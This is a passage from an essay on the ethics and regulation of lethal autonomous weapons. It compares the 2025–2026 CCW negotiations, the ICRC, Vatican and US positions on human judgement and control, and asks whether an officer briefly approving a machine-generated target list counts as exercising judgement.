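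His evidence about soldiers could still be a problem for them. If fear and exhaustion often prevent soldiers from controlling their impulses or responding to reasons, many may not be duty-bearers when they fire, and the people they shoot would have the same complaint as the victims of a machine. This is probably too strong, because a frightened soldier who makes poor decisions can usually still recognise a reason to stop. The captain is a better example for Heller. She is safe, rested and sane, but the army's own procedure keeps her from using her judgement.

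### What governments are asked to require

Governments have spent years negotiating over how much human involvement to demand. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Human Rights Watch, the final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group's chair presented the report the following week and said that it also specifies how people are to exercise that control and judgement, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

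This falls short of requiring a person to decide on each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in 2025 the chair had asked delegations whether, in some situations, people could exercise their judgement before the system selects and engages a target. According to the UN transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the negotiations that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. This is only Turkey's reading, but Russia also wants states to decide what form human control takes. On such readings, the officer who sends her machine into the wood until noon could comply by choosing the wood, the hour and the kind of target.

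The negotiators also ask for a human rather than specifically a duty-bearer, mainly so that somebody obeys the law and answers for breaking it. A sociopath who understood the rules could fill that role. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control. The group therefore praised measures that would help users understand how their weapons work.

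The captain's case is harder for negotiators. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed a sentence in an early draft that extended the category to weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation". That sentence would have covered a machine with a button that someone always presses. The main sentence of the 2026 characterisation, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), refers only to a system able to act "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A government could argue that 20 seconds at a screen is an intervention. EJIL: Talk! notes that the definition may also cover networked software that only feeds information to a weapon. So the rules might cover Lavender as part of a larger system, or an officer's approval might keep it outside them.

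Two other weaknesses affect the officer who approves the list. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the December draft for calling for human judgement without clearly prohibiting systems that lack it. The group later reported that the final version had also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. An officer who can't learn why the software picked a man has little basis for judging that choice, however long she spends on it.

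The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. It would allow others only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains military, whereas a bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Under this proposal, no autonomous weapon could be sent after the sentry in the wood. But the ICRC's reasons are mostly about risk: the machine may shoot someone who is wounded or surrendering, police may start to use it, and armed groups may get hold of it. The first risk wouldn't apply to a machine that never made mistakes, and the ICRC doesn't say in the paper that such a machine would still wrong the sentry.

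The Holy See comes much closer to Skerker and colleagues. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial intelligence, objects that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". They would lack it however well they behaved. The note also treats the capacity as uniquely human, whereas Skerker and colleagues would accept an alien who had it. Catholic World News reports (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026) that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about the use of force must stay under human oversight. Oversight is a weaker demand than judgement, and the captain at her screen could claim to be providing oversight.

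The United States asks for the least. Its Defense Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot open. In a paper submitted to the UN talks in 2018, the United States explained that what matters is whether the machine carries out the intentions of its commanders and operators. On that view, the officer in the wood exercises her judgement when she sends the weapon, and she needs no further say in which sentry it shoots. Critics of the martial contract would defend her in nearly the same way.

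On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, and gave experts two years to write them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. If the experts want their rules to cover an officer with a long list and 20 seconds for each name, they will need something like the 2024 sentence about nominal input. They will also have to say what counts as more than nominal input, perhaps by requiring that the officer can see the evidence, has time to read it, and sometimes rejects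 wrong names that the army includes as a test.
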